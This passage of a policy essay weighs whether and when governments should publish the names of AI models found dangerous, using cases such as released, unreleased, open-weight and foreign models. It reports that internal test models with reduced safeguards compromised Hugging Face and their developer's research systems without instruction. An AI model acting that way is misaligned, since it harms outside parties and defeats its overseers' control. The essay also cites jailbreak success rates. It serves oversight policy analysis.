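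Unlike the public, legislators and auditors can compare the treatment of two companies' unreleased models without revealing that either model exists, and they can read the test records in full. If Congress gave it access, GAO could audit the NSA's designations and publish its conclusions without the sensitive details, much as it did with the attack plans.

Legislative committees that review the findings in secret also have weaknesses. A committee controlled by the president's party may not look hard for favouritism. Few legislators could spot an error in a cyber test without expert help. More people would also know the secret, and any of them could leak it.

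### What the current proposals would publish

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's test, which would provide some of that expert help. The Department of Defense would appoint the centres, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's process for approving the security of cloud services. An extra assessor would take time and money, but the Federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. The Federation also wants the criteria for "trusted partners" to be published, but neither proposal would make the names of covered models public.

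A Tech Policy Press article with five questions for the US government treats training compute and capability tests only as reasons to look closely at a model, so its questions would not lead to a list of dangerous models. Tech Policy Press also published a recommendation for yearly statistics and public notices of restrictions, but a notice would name a model only after the government had acted against it.

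In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public catalogue of the points in a model's development where the developer must make a judgment that science cannot settle. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. One of Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes. If the AI Office recorded such choices in a common format, readers could judge whether two developers' results were comparable. They would learn more about how a developer reached its conclusions than they would from a name on a list, but the catalogue would take much longer to read.

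The most ambitious of these plans, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is an unsigned document that appeared on the Washington Sun's website in November 2026. A politician may have written it, since it appeals to courage and to "the American people". Under the plan, NIST, the national laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of hazard levels and on the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, a much broader range than the cyber test in Executive Order 14409. The agencies would have to publish the levels within six months.

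The same document proposes a permanent team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check that the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. This arrangement would treat a model's hazard and its safeguards separately, as a good designation should, and the government would have inspectors who could verify the safeguards before anyone published the model's name.

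The framework doesn't say that officials would publish models' names or levels. Its scale is based partly on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and laboratories often announce their own level. AI developers might do the same, especially if customers came to see a high level as a sign of quality. If developers didn't announce their models' levels, the public would know how the top level was defined but not whether any model had reached it.

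### Four models, the same questions

The best choice depends on the model. Officials can ask what the public would learn if the model were named, who could misuse that knowledge, whether a delay would give anyone time to reduce the harm, and who needs the findings immediately.

**A released closed model.** GPT-6.2 Astra's name and many of its test results are already public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 models by name but keeps its test questions private. In one of its tests, a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards had a 1.4 percent chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Astra and a 5.7 percent chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, an attacker would need about 50 tries to have an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon.

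Listing both models without reasons would hide this difference. Naming a released model therefore does little harm, but most of the benefit comes from publishing the reasons. Officials should say whether they are describing hazard or risk, and which version and access setting they tested. A short delay in publishing makes sense if they have found a way around the safeguards that the developer can still fix.

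For an unreleased internal model, the name is the sensitive detail, because publishing it could alert thieves that the model is worth stealing. Buyers have no use for the name, since they can't buy the model. But the model may still endanger people outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

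Officials could give the full findings to inspectors and legislators at once. They could publish the model's name when the developer releases or announces the model, or once they have verified its security. If the model causes an incident, they could publish the technical signs of the attack within days without naming the model.

Officials gain nothing by waiting to name an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Nobody needs to steal the weights, and neither the developer nor the government can add safeguards to the copies. A rule that officials may publish a name only after verifying the protections would keep this model's name secret forever, because the condition could never be met. Defenders need to know about the model quickly, because criminals can already use it.

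The warning will probably draw some attackers to the model. Officials can't prevent that, but they can withhold working attacks and instructions for removing the safeguards, and publish the rest. If they test the model before its weights are public, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, they have a few days to try to persuade the developer to delay the release, and they should publish after that.

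If a foreign model is public, officials should publish the same information about it as they would about a domestic one. They can still send the developer their findings and invite a reply, even if they have no power over the developer. But if they know about a secret foreign model through spying, naming it could expose their source, so only legislators and auditors with security clearances should see the findings.

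Which models count as foreign also depends on who is publishing. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are foreign to the European Commission, which the AI Act requires to list models that meet the Act's criteria. The US government could therefore keep its own list secret and still see many of the same names on a European one. The European list relies mainly on training compute, so it would not reveal the NSA's judgment, but it would weaken the argument that the names themselves are too dangerous to publish.

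| Model | What the name would add | Would a delay help? | What officials could publish immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released closed model | An independent judgment about a known product | Yes, briefly, if the developer can fix its safeguards | Name, reasons and summary results |
| Unreleased internal model | Possibly the fact that it exists | Yes, until release or verified security | Advice and signs of any attack, without the name |
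| Open-weight model already downloaded | A warning about something anyone can use | No | Name, reasons and advice for defenders |
| Foreign model, public | The same as for a domestic model | The same as for a domestic model | The same as for a domestic model |
| Foreign model, known through spying | The fact that someone has found out | Only if the model becomes public | Nothing specific to the model |

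### What silence reveals

Once a government normally publishes its results, people will notice when it doesn't. Suppose officials test every major model at its release, and a fifth of the models qualify as dangerous. They publish 95 percent of the harmless results within 60 days, but they hold back every dangerous model's name until its security improves. If 60 days pass without a result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

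0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

If officials withhold a model's results, a reader can still be 83 percent sure that the model is dangerous. To lower that to 50 percent, officials would have to withhold a quarter of the harmless results too, which would be unfair to the developers of those models and annoying for everyone else.

A simpler solution is to publish every result, good or bad, on the same schedule. If all results came out 90 days after testing, silence on day 60 would leave the reader's estimate at 20 percent. The problem returns if officials need more than 90 days to secure one of the models. American agencies sometimes answer requests for records by refusing to confirm or deny that the records exist, and an AI regulator could do the same. But it would have to give that answer about harmless models too, or the answer would reveal which models it judged dangerous.

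Keeping the names secret can also reassure people who should be worried. When the FDIC still published the total assets of the banks on its problem bank list, anyone could tell that a bank larger than the total was not on it. According to Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Problem Bank List Grew by 8 Lenders Last Quarter*, the 52 banks on the list at the end of 2023 had $66.3 billion in combined assets, which in effect cleared every larger bank. But being off the list did not mean a bank was safe. Thomas reports in *The FDIC's badly inaccurate problem bank list should be shut down* that the three largest banks that failed in 2023 had not been on it, while a big bank that had been on it for more than a year survived.

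A model may be missing from a government's list of dangerous AI models because officials never got to test it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A reader who found no UK AISI report on that model could wrongly conclude that it was harmless, or that the results were too alarming to publish. For released models, officials could prevent both mistakes by also listing the models they have not tested and saying when a developer refused access. They can't do this for an unannounced model, but outsiders don't expect results for one before its release.

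Publishing the total number of designated models can also reveal the existence of secret ones. If officials reported five designated models but named only three, a rival's spies would learn that two more existed and could then look for them. Officials could avoid this by counting only released models in the public total and reporting unreleased ones to Congress.

Stopping publication is also awkward. The number of problem banks fell from 68 to 66 in the quarter when the FDIC stopped publishing their total assets, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2024*, so the count didn't suggest a crisis. Richter's readers still wondered which large bank the agency was protecting. If an AI regulator named models for two years and then stopped, people would wonder whether it was protecting whichever model had just come out.
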